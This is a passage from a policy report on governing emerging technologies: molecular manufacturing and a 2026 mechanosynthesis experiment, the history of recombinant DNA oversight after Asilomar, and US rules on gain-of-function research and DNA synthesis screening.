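Some of the safety work has shifted to plastics. Researchers at NIOSH adapted a method for examining carbon nanotubes so that it could identify tiny plastic fragments in human brain, kidney and liver tissue. The Environmental Protection Agency still maintains its database on engineered nanomaterials, but the Council's account of recent progress gives a great deal of space to plastic particles that were not deliberately made small. Twenty years of work on nanoparticles made the plastics research possible, but that research may leave less time for studying nanotubes,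 especially if the budget shrinks.

### What the 2006 review could not predict

None of these rules or budgets deals with machines that build things molecule by molecule. The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) was the last official study to examine whether such machines could work. Congress had asked only about self-assembly, and that question was easy to answer because manufacturers already used self-assembly to make membranes and simple medical sensors.

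The committee then took up the larger question on its own initiative, partly because self-assembly has no way of correcting mistakes. Even if each part has only a tiny chance of ending up in the wrong place, almost every copy of a sufficiently complicated product will contain a serious error. A factory for complex objects would need more control over where the parts go.

To make large objects, a molecular factory would also have to work very fast, make very few errors and waste almost no energy. Eric Drexler had calculated that this was possible. The committee accepted that the technical arguments were based on established science, but it had hardly any experiments to check them against. The tools for building such a factory existed only as computer models, and researchers could use a model to show that a structure would be stable without knowing how to make it.

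The committee compared this work to the Russian engineer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space rockets and to current studies of space elevators. Rockets reached orbit 54 years after Tsiolkovsky's paper, while nobody has built a space elevator, so the comparison favored neither supporters nor skeptics. The committee concluded that the range of reactions, error rates, speed and efficiency of such systems "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". It recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations and connect them to the theory.

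This verdict treated molecular manufacturing as speculative but did not rule it out. It was much more open than the verdict the Royal Society's working group had given on self-replicating machines two years earlier.

### A machine that places carbon

Twenty years later, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, reported the kind of demonstration the committee had wanted. They work at CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company that receives money from the Canadian government and the Canadian Bank Note Company. Their co-authors include Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who have promoted molecular manufacturing for decades.

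*Mechanosynthesis* means making chemical bonds by moving molecules into position. The team used a scanning tunnelling microscope, which normally passes a sharp tip over a surface and detects atoms from a tiny electric current. They turned this arrangement around. Molecules standing upright on a silicon surface served as the tips, and the team built on a flat silicon chip that faced them. Each of these "tool" molecules carried a pair of carbon atoms at its end, under a protective iodine atom. The work took place at 4 kelvin, about −269 °C, and went as follows:

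1. Voltage pulses removed two hydrogen atoms from the chip, which left two reactive silicon atoms at the chosen spot.
2. A higher voltage, applied away from that spot, removed the iodine from a tool.
3. The team lined up the tool with the spot and set the voltage to zero, so that no current could drive the reaction.
4. They brought the two surfaces together and apart repeatedly, going 50 picometres closer each time (less than half the length of the carbon pair) and taking an image after every attempt.
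5. The carbon bonded to the silicon, and as the surfaces separated, the pair broke off the tool and stayed on the chip.
6. The team moved to a fresh tool molecule to look at the result.

This gave the intended product in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93%. The team placed nine pairs in the shape of an X, and the finished structures lasted for days or weeks. They also added pairs to ones already on the chip, making chains of four carbon atoms in a form nobody had reported before. The hardest step, completing two such chains side by side, worked in 27 of 32 attempts. The team identified the products indirectly, by comparing microscope images with simulations and ruling out other structures, but several independent checks agreed.

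In the experiment, the tool released its carbon in the right place more than nine times out of ten, which answers Richard Smalley's "sticky fingers" objection for this reaction. Theory alone might not have settled the point, because in a simplified calculation the carbon's bond to the tool was very slightly stronger than its bond to the chip. In practice, the bond to the tool usually broke.

The result also weakens two of Smalley's other claims. The "fat fingers" objection is weaker because hydrogen kept most of the neighbouring silicon atoms from reacting, so the team did not have to hold each of them in place. The tool pulled off a hydrogen atom by mistake in only 9 of 351 attempts across all four steps. The reaction also needed no water or other liquid, although Smalley had doubted in 2003 that a mechanical arm could direct chemistry without one. These findings apply to one kind of reaction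 at an extremely low temperature, and other reactions would need their own tests.

The experiment is very far from manufacturing. Cowie and colleagues do not report how fast they built, but each pair of atoms needed a fresh tool and a series of images. Even at one pair per second, a machine would take almost ten million billion years to make the 30 grams of product in Smalley's 2001 example.

Errors are also a problem. If each placement succeeds 93% of the time, the chance of nine in a row succeeding is about 54%, and the chance of a hundred is about 0.1%. The team could see mistakes in its images and might avoid or repair some of them, but a fast machine would need to do this automatically.

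Nothing in the experiment copied itself, either. Chemists made the tool molecules by ordinary methods, and the microscope cannot build any of its own parts. The experiment demonstrated one step of molecular manufacturing, but it did not bring grey goo noticeably closer.

### Who would notice further progress

Officials carried out some of the reviews they had promised, but these dealt with subjects other than molecular manufacturing. In 2007 the Council for Science and Technology, which advises the British prime minister, completed the first of two reviews the 2004 working group had wanted. It mainly criticised the government for spending too little on toxicology. The second review does not seem to have followed, though the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution published a report on nanomaterials in 2008. The government also opened a Horizon Scanning Centre in the mid-2000s, but the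 working group had not specified what should trigger a review of molecular manufacturing.

In the United States, regular reviews have continued under the 2003 Act. According to the National Academies' *Quadrennial Review of the National Nanotechnology Initiative (2025)*, each recent review has examined only a chosen part of the programme. The 2025 review covered laboratories, instruments and staff. It recommended a census of equipment available to researchers and that Congress rename the programme the "National Nanotechnology Infrastructure".

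A *governance gap* is a risk for which no body has a mandate, no rule applies and nobody is assigned to monitor it. Molecular manufacturing seems to fit, although it is hard to be certain that no official anywhere is responsible for it. The only US requirement to study self-replicating machines ended with the 2006 review. Canada's government is closely involved in the new research, but as an investor, through a fund for industrial innovation.

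Existing law would cover some of what a molecular factory sold. A new material would still be a chemical, for instance, and employers would still have to protect their workers. But rules that depend on tonnage are badly suited to a machine that can copy itself. Smalley's imaginary assembler of a billion atoms would weigh about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ grams if it were made of carbon. Its copies would pass the one-tonne threshold for registration under REACH after 66 doublings. If each doubling took 1,000 seconds, as in Drexler's example, that would take a little over 18 hours.

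## Recombinant DNA: how fears were narrowed and then relaxed after Asilomar

Nobody has built a self-replicating nanomachine, so officials had to judge grey goo mostly from arguments. By 1973, however, biologists could make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. Those who worried that it was dangerous could test it, but the tests would involve making the organisms they feared.

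### The fear and the pause

In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg and a student, Janet Mertz, were planning an experiment at Stanford University that would join DNA from a monkey virus to bacterial DNA. They then planned to put the combined DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters and had already contaminated some early polio vaccine. The available data on several million vaccine recipients showed no change in cancer rates, but nobody had yet done a thorough study. When Mertz described the plan at a summer workshop, an instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, reports that Pollack later spoke of a "pre-Hiroshima condition". Berg postponed the step of putting the DNA into bacteria.

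In June 1973 Herbert Boyer, a biochemist in San Francisco, told a conference about an enzyme that made the technique easy. It cuts DNA and leaves sticky ends, which will join to any other DNA cut by the same enzyme. The participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards. In July 1974 the resulting committee, chaired by Berg, asked scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. No law backed the request, but *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) found that everyone seems to have complied.

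The extreme scenario was that a harmless microbe would become harmful and spread. Berg recalled speculation about an epidemic of cancer. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, imagined gut bacteria that digested cellulose and so deprived people of the roughage their bowels need. Berg said that his committee, which had called for the pause, believed the experiments probably carried little or no risk, but that nobody could say the risk was zero.

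### Matching containment to risk

About 150 scientists, 90 of them American, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975 to decide whether to end the pause. They decided that most work could resume behind barriers as strong as the estimated risk required. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) reported this decision to the Academy in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*.

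| Estimated risk | What the experiment might produce | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Nothing likely to be harmful | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | A new type of organism, probably no more harmful than the old one | No sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets |
| Moderate | An organism that might well cause disease or disturb an ecosystem | Gloves, low air pressure to keep microbes in, weakened bacteria |
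| High | An organism that could do severe damage | Airlocks, showers, treatment of air and waste, thoroughly tested weakened bacteria |
| Too high for the time being | For example, anything containing toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous pathogens | None good enough, so scientists should wait |

The newest idea was to use weakened bacteria. Sydney Brenner, a biologist based in Britain, urged the participants to design microbes that could not survive outside a laboratory, so that an escape would not matter much.

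The other precautions were prompted by fear of a hypothetical epidemic, but they also helped protect people from a present harm, ordinary infections. Many molecular biologists had trained as biochemists and handled microbes carelessly. Specialists in dangerous organisms were horrified to see students pour gallons of culture down the drain. Berg and the Harvard geneticist George Church later counted better laboratory safety among Asilomar's main achievements.

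Grace points out that such precautions work much better against some harms than others. Suppose an organism would escape about once a month, and better procedures halve the rate. If the organism causes stomach aches, there will be half as many outbreaks. But if the first escape would destroy civilisation, the procedures only delay that by about a month.

On the last evening, lawyers told the scientists what they might owe if their work hurt somebody. Berg remembered that several "blanched". The next morning, only four or five people voted against the organisers' draft. One was James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, who had signed the call for a pause seven months earlier. The organisers expected to revise the rules as evidence arrived and proposed annual meetings to do so. The Royal Society's working group on nanotechnology later proposed only two reviews.

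### What the organisers left out

David Baltimore, one of the organisers, announced in the opening session that the meeting would not discuss the genetic engineering of people or the use of the technique in weapons. Berg later explained that scientists suspected the Russians, and perhaps the Americans, of weapons research, but felt they had no control over it and little useful to say. They also had only three and a half days. Another reason, according to Cobb (2025) in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, is that the Biological Weapons Convention seemed to have settled the matter. The Convention came into force in March 1975, a month after the conference, and bans biological weapons agents "whatever their origin or method of production", which includes engineered ones.

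One of the conference's own working groups, led by the microbiologist Richard Novick, took up military uses anyway. It called them "perhaps the greatest potential for biohazards" from altered microbes and asked for an explicit ban by treaty. The organisers' final statement mentioned possible long-term problems in industry, medicine and agriculture, but not weapons. After the conference, however, Baltimore, one of the organisers, wrote to the US arms control agency to ask whether the Biological Weapons Convention covered recombinant DNA. In 1982 Novick and a colleague asked the committee in charge of the American safety guidelines to add a ban on weapons. The committee left the guidelines unchanged and cited the convention.

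Weapons were never on the scientists' agenda, so they were not displaced by accidents. The organisers limited the subject to what they thought they could manage, and assumed that diplomats were dealing with the rest. Baltimore has suggested that worry about engineered weapons later drew attention away from natural pathogens, which he considers more useful to an attacker. This is one participant's impression, and Grace gives no figures to support it.

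### The 1976 guidelines and how they loosened

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, adopted the Asilomar draft as interim rules the day after the conference ended. In June 1976 it issued full guidelines, which set four levels of physical containment and three of biological containment. They also prohibited six kinds of experiment, including deliberately releasing organisms with recombinant DNA into the environment. An institution that broke the rules could lose its NIH grants. Companies generally followed the rules, though they did not have to.

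The middle level of biological containment allowed no more than one weakened bacterium in 100 million to survive outside its special laboratory conditions. A dense culture has about a billion cells per millilitre, so 10 litres contain about 10¹³. If all of them escaped, up to 100,000 (10¹³ ÷ 10⁸) could survive. This helps to explain why both Asilomar and the NIH treated harmful cultures of more than 10 litres as a separate problem.

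Some people remained worried despite the guidelines. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped some of the work at Harvard and MIT for several months and set up a review board of mostly non-scientists. Members of Congress drafted bills to regulate the research, but none became law.

The NIH began to loosen the rules substantially at the end of 1978, when it lowered many containment levels and exempted some experiments altogether. In 1980 it moved most work with K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, to the lowest level. By 1982 it had replaced the outright prohibitions with case-by-case review. High-school students now do recombinant DNA experiments that the 1974 committee would have wanted to consider carefully.

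### How much the evidence could support

Officials relied on three kinds of evidence. The first was expert opinion about K-12. At Asilomar, the British bacteriologist Ephraim Anderson had asked which members of Novick's group had experience with organisms that could cause epidemics, and they sheepishly admitted they had too little. A workshop at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977 brought in people with that experience, who concluded that inserting foreign DNA was very unlikely to turn K-12 into an epidemic pathogen, because the strain had lived in laboratories for half a century and was poor at colonising the gut. This was good evidence about K-12 itself, but some participants complained afterwards that the official summary overstated the agreement, since the workshop had not settled whether K-12 could pass its new DNA to hardier bacteria.

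The NIH also paid for tests in animals. In the best-known test, scientists put DNA from a mouse virus into weakened *E. coli* and fed the bacteria to mice, which did not become infected. The result weighed against the scenario that had worried Pollack. But critics pointed out that some forms of the joined DNA did infect mice when injected, and that a test of one virus in one kind of bacterium could not represent every combination. The sociologist Sheldon Krimsky concluded that the NIH's few risk experiments left some of the main questions unanswered.

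The third kind of evidence was that nothing went wrong, and its strength depends on the number of experiments. If each experiment independently has a chance *p* of starting an outbreak, the chance of no outbreak in *n* experiments is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls below 5% once *p* is more than about 3/*n*. After 3,000 experiments without an outbreak, a risk of 1 in 1,000 per experiment would still be plausible. Berg wrote in 2004 that scientists had done hundreds of millions of experiments. After 300 million without an outbreak, the highest plausible risk would be about 1 in 100 million per experiment.

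The record was fairly weak evidence when officials began to relax the rules but became very strong later. In the early years it left out the experiments that the guidelines had banned, which were the ones most likely to go wrong. It also counts only harm that somebody noticed. Krimsky observed that laboratories at the time of Asilomar had no programmes to check whether workers caught the organisms they handled, so a cancer that appeared decades later could easily have escaped notice.

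As a safeguard, biologists disabled some *E. coli* by removing genes for making essential nutrients, expecting the bacteria to starve in a sewer. Church and his colleagues later found that the disabled bacteria could live on nutrients from the burst cells of ordinary *E. coli*, which are plentiful in sewers. The lack of any disaster suggests that the organisms were harmless, but it doesn't show that they were well contained.

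### Evidence or politics

Donald Fredrickson, who ran the NIH while it wrote and loosened the guidelines, described Asilomar as an honest attempt to manage ignorance. He also argued that nobody should judge the conference by what happened afterwards, whether the absence of the feared accidents or the medical benefits that followed.

In *Molecular Politics*, the historian Susan Wright gives a less flattering account of the same years. She argues that much scientific uncertainty persisted throughout, so the evidence alone cannot explain the policy. In her view, Asilomar had already determined who would make the decisions by treating the issue as a technical one for biomedical researchers. The official programme, the National Academy of Sciences' *International Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), supports her on that point. It allowed twenty minutes for the history and aims of the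 meeting before moving on to methods of joining DNA and the ecology of gut bacteria.

Wright's comparison with Britain is useful because the British advisory committee included trade unionists who represented laboratory workers. British and American policy differed from 1976 to 1978, then became similar again. Wright attributes this convergence to pressure for deregulation and fear of losing business to other countries. But the evidence about K-12 reached both countries in the same years, so the comparison cannot separate its effect from that of commercial pressure. The evidence was probably enough to justify lower containment for K-12. Commercial pressure more plausibly explains how quickly the relaxation spread to other experiments, about which biologists knew less.

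A few weeks before Asilomar, Berg was horrified to learn that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, had quietly applied for a patent on the basic recombinant DNA technique. The patent eventually earned $250 million, according to Asimov's *The Biorisk Question*, an essay from a biotechnology company. Cobb thinks that the scientists' offer to regulate themselves would have looked self-serving if the public had known about the application. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, traces both the fear and the excitement to the same few experiments in Berg's laboratory.

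### What took over the agenda

In 1980 the US Supreme Court allowed a patent on a living bacterium, in a case brought by Ananda Chakrabarty, who had attended Asilomar for General Electric. Arguments followed about who could own organisms and about releasing them into the environment. In 1983 the NIH approved a field test of bacteria meant to protect crops from frost, but opponents sued, and the test did not take place until 1987. In 1986 the US government divided oversight of biotechnology among several agencies under existing laws, while the European Community adopted separate directives in 1990 for contained use and deliberate release.

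The next dispute was over food. Shops in the United States began selling a genetically modified tomato in 1994, and by the end of the decade European consumers and governments were resisting modified crops. The Cartagena Protocol, adopted in 2000 and in force since 2003, lets a country decide whether to accept modified seeds and other living modified organisms before the first shipment arrives. It covers biodiversity and trade but not weapons.

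None of this pushed laboratory accidents off the agenda, because most of the loosening of the rules had already happened. The NIH committee remained and turned to gene therapy. In 2019 the NIH renamed it and broadened its remit to cover new technologies.

### The Soviet programme

Five Soviet scientists attended Asilomar. At the end, one of them said that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community. The Soviet Union had signed the convention banning biological weapons, but it had recently begun a secret programme to build them with the new genetics, and Cobb reports that members of the delegation were involved. The programme employed tens of thousands of people. Outsiders learned its scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992. According to a later Federation of American Scientists account cited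 by Grace, the work included making pathogens resistant to antibiotics and vaccines.

The 1974 pause and the 1976 guidelines had covered experiments of this kind and kept American academics from accidentally producing the results that Soviet laboratories were seeking.

Engineered weapons were not necessarily the greater danger in practice. No known outbreak came from them, and the anthrax that leaked from the weapons plant in Sverdlovsk was not engineered. Grace judges that recombinant DNA has not made biological warfare much more dangerous, but that judgement relies heavily on Baltimore's opinion, and a secret programme whose weapons were never used in a war is a poor test of it. Still, hundreds of millions of ordinary experiments have produced no documented public health hazard, while a government put enormous effort into creating such hazards deliberately. Church thinks the people at Asilomar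 should have been worrying about deliberate misuse.

### Whether scientists could have governed it

Berg had a point about control. The NIH guidelines worked because American biologists needed NIH grants, which Soviet laboratories did not. Soviet scientists could not have exposed the programme safely, and the convention provided no inspectors. A stronger resolution from Asilomar would probably not have stopped the programme.

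But the organisers could easily have done more. They could have put the working group's warning into the final statement, or asked for a body of biologists to advise arms control officials on what the technique made possible. Warmbrod (2023), in *Biosecurity, Biosafety, and Dual Use*, describes expertise on biological weapons before 2001 as largely limited to historians, policymakers and diplomats, groups that included few of the people who best understood the new methods.

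Berg wrote that the organisers had expected others to deal with the excluded issues as they became "imminent and estimable". That rule is reasonable for gene therapy, which scientists develop in public, but it fails for a secret weapons programme, which can be well under way before outsiders can estimate it.

Opinions of the conference have divided along similar lines. *Asilomar* (Baltimore, 2017) called it a landmark in the social responsibility of scientists. The historian Charles Weiner, quoted by the campaign group GMWatch (2025), wrote that it dealt with "the means, not the ends". *Taking responsibility* (Hurlbut, 2025), written for the conference's fiftieth anniversary, argued that self-regulation had protected scientists' autonomy in the short run but had eventually made the public distrust them. Berg came to doubt that the model would work again, because newer disputes so often involved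 money and religious or ethical conflict.

About 300 people met at Asilomar in February 2025 to mark the anniversary, and this time they discussed weapons. Cobb, who took part, reports that the organisers had also wanted a debate about gain-of-function research on viruses, but hardly anyone discussed it, even though nobody had excluded the subject.

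## Synthetic biology: how catastrophic misuse came back onto the agenda

The organisers of Asilomar left biological weapons to diplomats, and for the next 25 years few biologists or research funders gave them much thought. In the autumn of 2001, somebody posted anthrax spores to American journalists and senators, killing five people and making 17 others ill.

New laws followed within months. Until then, American rules had mainly covered laboratories that shipped dangerous pathogens to one another. An act of June 2002 required anyone who wanted to keep a listed pathogen or toxin, known as a *select agent*, to register with the government, even if they did not ship it. Britain passed a comparable law in December 2001. Both laws are still in force and apply to laboratories regardless of who funds the work.

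Federal spending on biodefence also rose several-fold, and some scientists thought this reduced funding for their own research. In 2005 more than 700 microbiologists complained to the director of the NIH that grants for studying likely weapons agents had increased about fifteenfold, while grants for the harmless bacteria used as laboratory models had fallen by 41%. The NIH replied that the biodefence money was an addition to its budget. If so, the other grants might have shrunk anyway, and the microbiologists had not shown that biodefence spending caused the decline.

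The FBI eventually concluded that the letters came from Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the Army's biodefence laboratory, who died before he could be tried. The attack revived official fear of engineered pathogens, although it used a natural strain of anthrax and, if the FBI was right, was carried out by an expert rather than an amateur.

### From a poliovirus to a biosecurity board

In 2002 Eckard Wimmer and two colleagues at Stony Brook, New York, announced that they had made infectious poliovirus from synthetic DNA. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, point out that the result was not surprising. More than 20 years earlier, David Baltimore, one of the Asilomar organisers, had shown with a student that DNA copied from the virus was infectious. But Baltimore and his student had started with the real virus, while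 Wimmer's team needed only its published sequence and DNA from commercial suppliers. Wimmer called the work a warning about terrorism.

A National Research Council committee chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink proposed a response in October 2003. The Fink report named seven kinds of experiment that deserved expert review before anyone carried them out or published them, such as making a vaccine ineffective or a pathogen more transmissible. It proposed no bans. The local committees that already enforced the recombinant DNA guidelines would do most of the reviewing, which would extend the Asilomar system to misuse, a subject Asilomar had left out.

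The government took up another of the report's recommendations in 2004 by creating the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity. The board could advise officials, scientists and journals, but it could not forbid anything.

### The bird-flu papers and the funding pause

The board's hardest case came in 2011. Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, both funded by the NIH, had each altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. In December the board recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the work.

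The next month, flu researchers agreed to a voluntary pause, which lasted a year. Meanwhile, a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing in full, partly because countries watching for dangerous changes in wild viruses could use the results. In March 2012 the board looked at revised versions of the papers and changed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both appeared in full that spring and summer.

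The episode showed that no one could do much once an experiment was finished. On 29 March 2012, the day before the board announced its new advice, the government issued a policy that moved the review to an earlier stage. Agencies had to check whether the projects they funded on 15 dangerous agents could produce any of seven kinds of worrying result. A 2014 policy gave universities the same duty as a condition of funding.

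The dispute over the papers had been mainly about misuse, but accidents led the government to restrict funding in 2014. In June dozens of workers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have been exposed to live anthrax, and in July a scientist found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the NIH campus. In October the White House stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or transmissible.

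The pause ended in December 2017. The policy that replaced it let the health department fund such work after a special review, but only a handful of projects went through that review in the first five years. Supporters of stricter rules took this to mean that the policy's definition of such work was too narrow. It could also mean that few scientists were proposing such experiments.

### From review to prohibition

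COVID-19 made the subject far more political, because some people suspected that the virus had come from a laboratory while others thought the evidence pointed to infected animals. A broader review policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but the day before, President Trump signed an executive order that told agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research and to write a stricter policy.

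That policy is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026. It prohibits federal funding for research that seeks any of seven outcomes, or has a substantial risk of producing one, if the result could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a biological agent more harmful or transmissible, helping it resist treatment, and recreating an extinct one. In 2012, nearly the same seven outcomes led only to a review, and only for 15 agents, whereas the ban now covers any agent.

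The policy applies to scientists and institutions that receive federal money for the life sciences. Before applying for a grant, scientists must state in writing whether their project might qualify. A single independent body reviews doubtful projects and can audit up to a quarter of the statements that a project raises no concern. Anyone who finds that approved work has come to involve prohibited research must stop the work at once and report it within 24 hours. Violators can lose their grants and be barred from federal life-science funding for up to five years.

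The NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) called the policy the first explicit prohibition of such research. It was the first to prohibit the category, but the NIH's 1976 guidelines had already prohibited some of the same work, including certain transfers of drug resistance.

*美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reported that even the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a longtime advocate of stricter oversight, thought the policy could turn out either too loose or too strict. The policy's text gives some grounds for this view, since its main table lists dangerous gain-of-function research as prohibited, while a footnote asks officials to weigh the possible benefit to new medicines against the harm. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall expected the policy to discourage infectious disease research in general.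 About half of the 40 projects that the government suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reported that other specialists feared the restrictions would leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

The policy cannot bind laboratories that take no federal money, and only "strongly encourage[s]" them to follow similar procedures. A footnote says that stopping all such research would require a new statute. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. The gap is somewhat smaller because institutions with any federal life-science grants must report relevant privately funded work every year. Research done purely on computers is also exempt unless it involves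 a listed foreign country, institution or person. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) noted that the White House will set up a group to monitor developments in work that combines biology and AI.

### Screening DNA orders

Biologists usually buy synthetic DNA from companies, so those companies can check what a customer is ordering and why. Some began doing this before any government told them to. After the anthrax letters, Blue Heron, an American DNA company, agreed to test software that compared orders with the genomes of select agents. In 2004, George Church proposed screening every order, licensing the machines that make DNA and creating a clearing house to investigate suspicious requests.

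Congress instead made it a crime that year to produce smallpox virus without permission, with a sentence of 25 years to life. The law defined the virus so broadly that it arguably covered the smallpox vaccine. DNA companies worried that they might commit a felony by filling an ordinary order.

In June 2006 a *Guardian* reporter, using an invented company's name, had a small piece of smallpox DNA delivered to a house in London. The piece was chosen to be harmless, but the story embarrassed the industry, and seven companies formed a consortium that summer to agree on precautions. In December the biosecurity board recommended mandatory screening standards and suggested requiring federally funded scientists to buy from companies that met them. Officials preferred voluntary guidance, which they could update as the science changed and which needed no new regulator. They published it in 2010. According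 to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, it was the first such guidance from a national government.

Voluntary screening has an economic weakness. Experts have to review doubtful orders, and their time became a larger share of the cost as DNA got cheaper. In 2009 two of the largest manufacturers proposed replacing expert review with an automatic check against a preselected list of worrying sequences, which they would keep updated. The check would have been faster but less thorough, and they withdrew the proposal within months after criticism. They then helped found the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Under its protocol, described in *Next Steps for Access to Safe, Secure DNA Synthesis*, members supply genes from regulated pathogens only to laboratories doing demonstrably legitimate research. A company outside the consortium could still save money by screening orders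 less carefully.

The government finally tied screening to research funding in April 2024, more than 17 years after the board had suggested it. The May 2025 order then required agencies to revise or replace that framework within 90 days, which took them a year and a half. The new policy appeared on 5 November 2026 and will be fully in force in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, sets out the main requirements:

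- Recipients of federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers.
- Suppliers must verify their customers, screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA), report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.
- New benchtop machines must refuse any job that an approved screening system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

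The biggest change is in who checks the suppliers. Under the 2024 framework, suppliers largely vouched for their own compliance, as the CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will now set standards and test the screening systems.

Biosecurity specialists interviewed about the policy generally welcomed it, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a report in a Chinese science newspaper. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get enough money to do the work in time. Gronvall pointed out that the rules do not cover machines laboratories already own. She also wanted more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help in both natural and engineered pandemics.

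In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Mehta and Hopkins (2026) count three federal actions on screening between 2006 and 2018 and 18 between 2022 and early 2026. This is good evidence that attention has risen but much weaker evidence that control has, because the 18 include letters, strategy papers and bills that have not become law. Two bills before Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, would cover private buyers too. DNA manufacturers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI backed mandatory screening in an open letter in June, according to the FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

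| Rule in late 2026 | Who must follow it | Whether it binds |
|---|---|---|
| US select agent rules | Anyone in the country who holds a listed pathogen or toxin | Yes, by law |
| US policy on high-risk research, July 2026 | Recipients of federal life-science funding | As a condition of funding, while agencies are still putting it into practice |
| US policy on DNA orders, November 2026 | Recipients of federal life-science funding, and suppliers that want their custom | As a condition of funding, fully from October 2027 |
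| UK law on listed pathogens, 2001 | Laboratories that hold them | Yes, by law |
| UK guidance on DNA orders, October 2024 | Suppliers and users of synthetic DNA | No |
| EU Biotech Act, proposed December 2025 | All businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA in the EU | Not yet |

The European proposal would go furthest. It would require screening regardless of the customer, with fines of up to 5% of a company's worldwide annual revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect adoption in 2027. In June 2026 ministers agreed on a companion directive (Euronews, *EU ministers reach consensus on Biotech Act directive*, 2026), but the screening rules are in a separate text.

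Mehta and Hopkins, who work at a Johns Hopkins centre that has long supported screening, argue that American rules could affect about half of the world's orders, since foreign suppliers want American customers. That would be plausible for a law covering the whole American market, but the November policy gives suppliers to private laboratories much less reason to comply.

### Prudent vigilance and the campaign over present concerns

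Officials always heard about other aspects of synthetic biology besides misuse. In May 2010 the J. Craig Venter Institute announced that its scientists had made a bacterium controlled by a genome they had assembled from synthetic DNA. President Obama asked his bioethics commission, chaired by the political scientist Amy Gutmann, to examine the whole field.

The commission reported in December with 18 recommendations and a principle it called "prudent vigilance". Under this principle, officials should let research proceed while they keep assessing its risks and benefits, and tighten the rules if the evidence changes. The commission saw no need for a moratorium or new regulations at that point. Prudent vigilance was a middle course between banning a technology until someone proves it safe and permitting it until someone proves it harmful. The difficulty is that someone must keep monitoring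 the research after the commission has finished its work.

More than 50 campaign groups rejected the report. In 2012, 111 organisations called for a moratorium on releasing synthetic organisms or using them commercially. They included Friends of the Earth and the ETC Group, which had earlier campaigned against nanomaterials. The groups worried about organisms escaping from tanks and fields, about corporate ownership, and about what would happen to farmers if engineered microbes replaced their crops.

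Their best-known example was artemisinin, a malaria drug that manufacturers extract from sweet wormwood grown by small farmers in Asia and Africa. In 2013 the drug company Sanofi began producing it using engineered yeast. Farmers' sales didn't collapse as feared. A glut made the plant version cheaper than the yeast version, and within a few years Sanofi was selling its factory. One market can't rule out harm to growers of vanilla or saffron, but the case shows that a harm to livelihoods can be just as speculative as a pandemic.

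Members of the Convention on Biological Diversity took up these concerns, and since 2010 they have discussed synthetic biology and urged caution about releasing its products. The United States has never joined the convention, and misuse was handled mostly by American security officials and research funders, so the two sets of concerns rarely competed for meeting time or funding. New Zealand is an exception, where a bill that would make DNA screening compulsory has stalled because of its provisions on genetically modified organisms.

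### Whether misuse is as easy as policy assumes

The most thorough critique of the turn towards misuse came from three social scientists at King's College London. In *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (2014), Catherine Jefferson, Filippa Lentzos and Claire Marris argued that officials were worrying about access to DNA and published sequences while overlooking the skills and organisations that biological work depends on. They identified five "myths":

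| Myth | Their objection |
|---|---|
| Synthetic biology lets people without training manipulate dangerous pathogens | The field hopes to make biology easy to engineer, but it is still difficult even for professionals |
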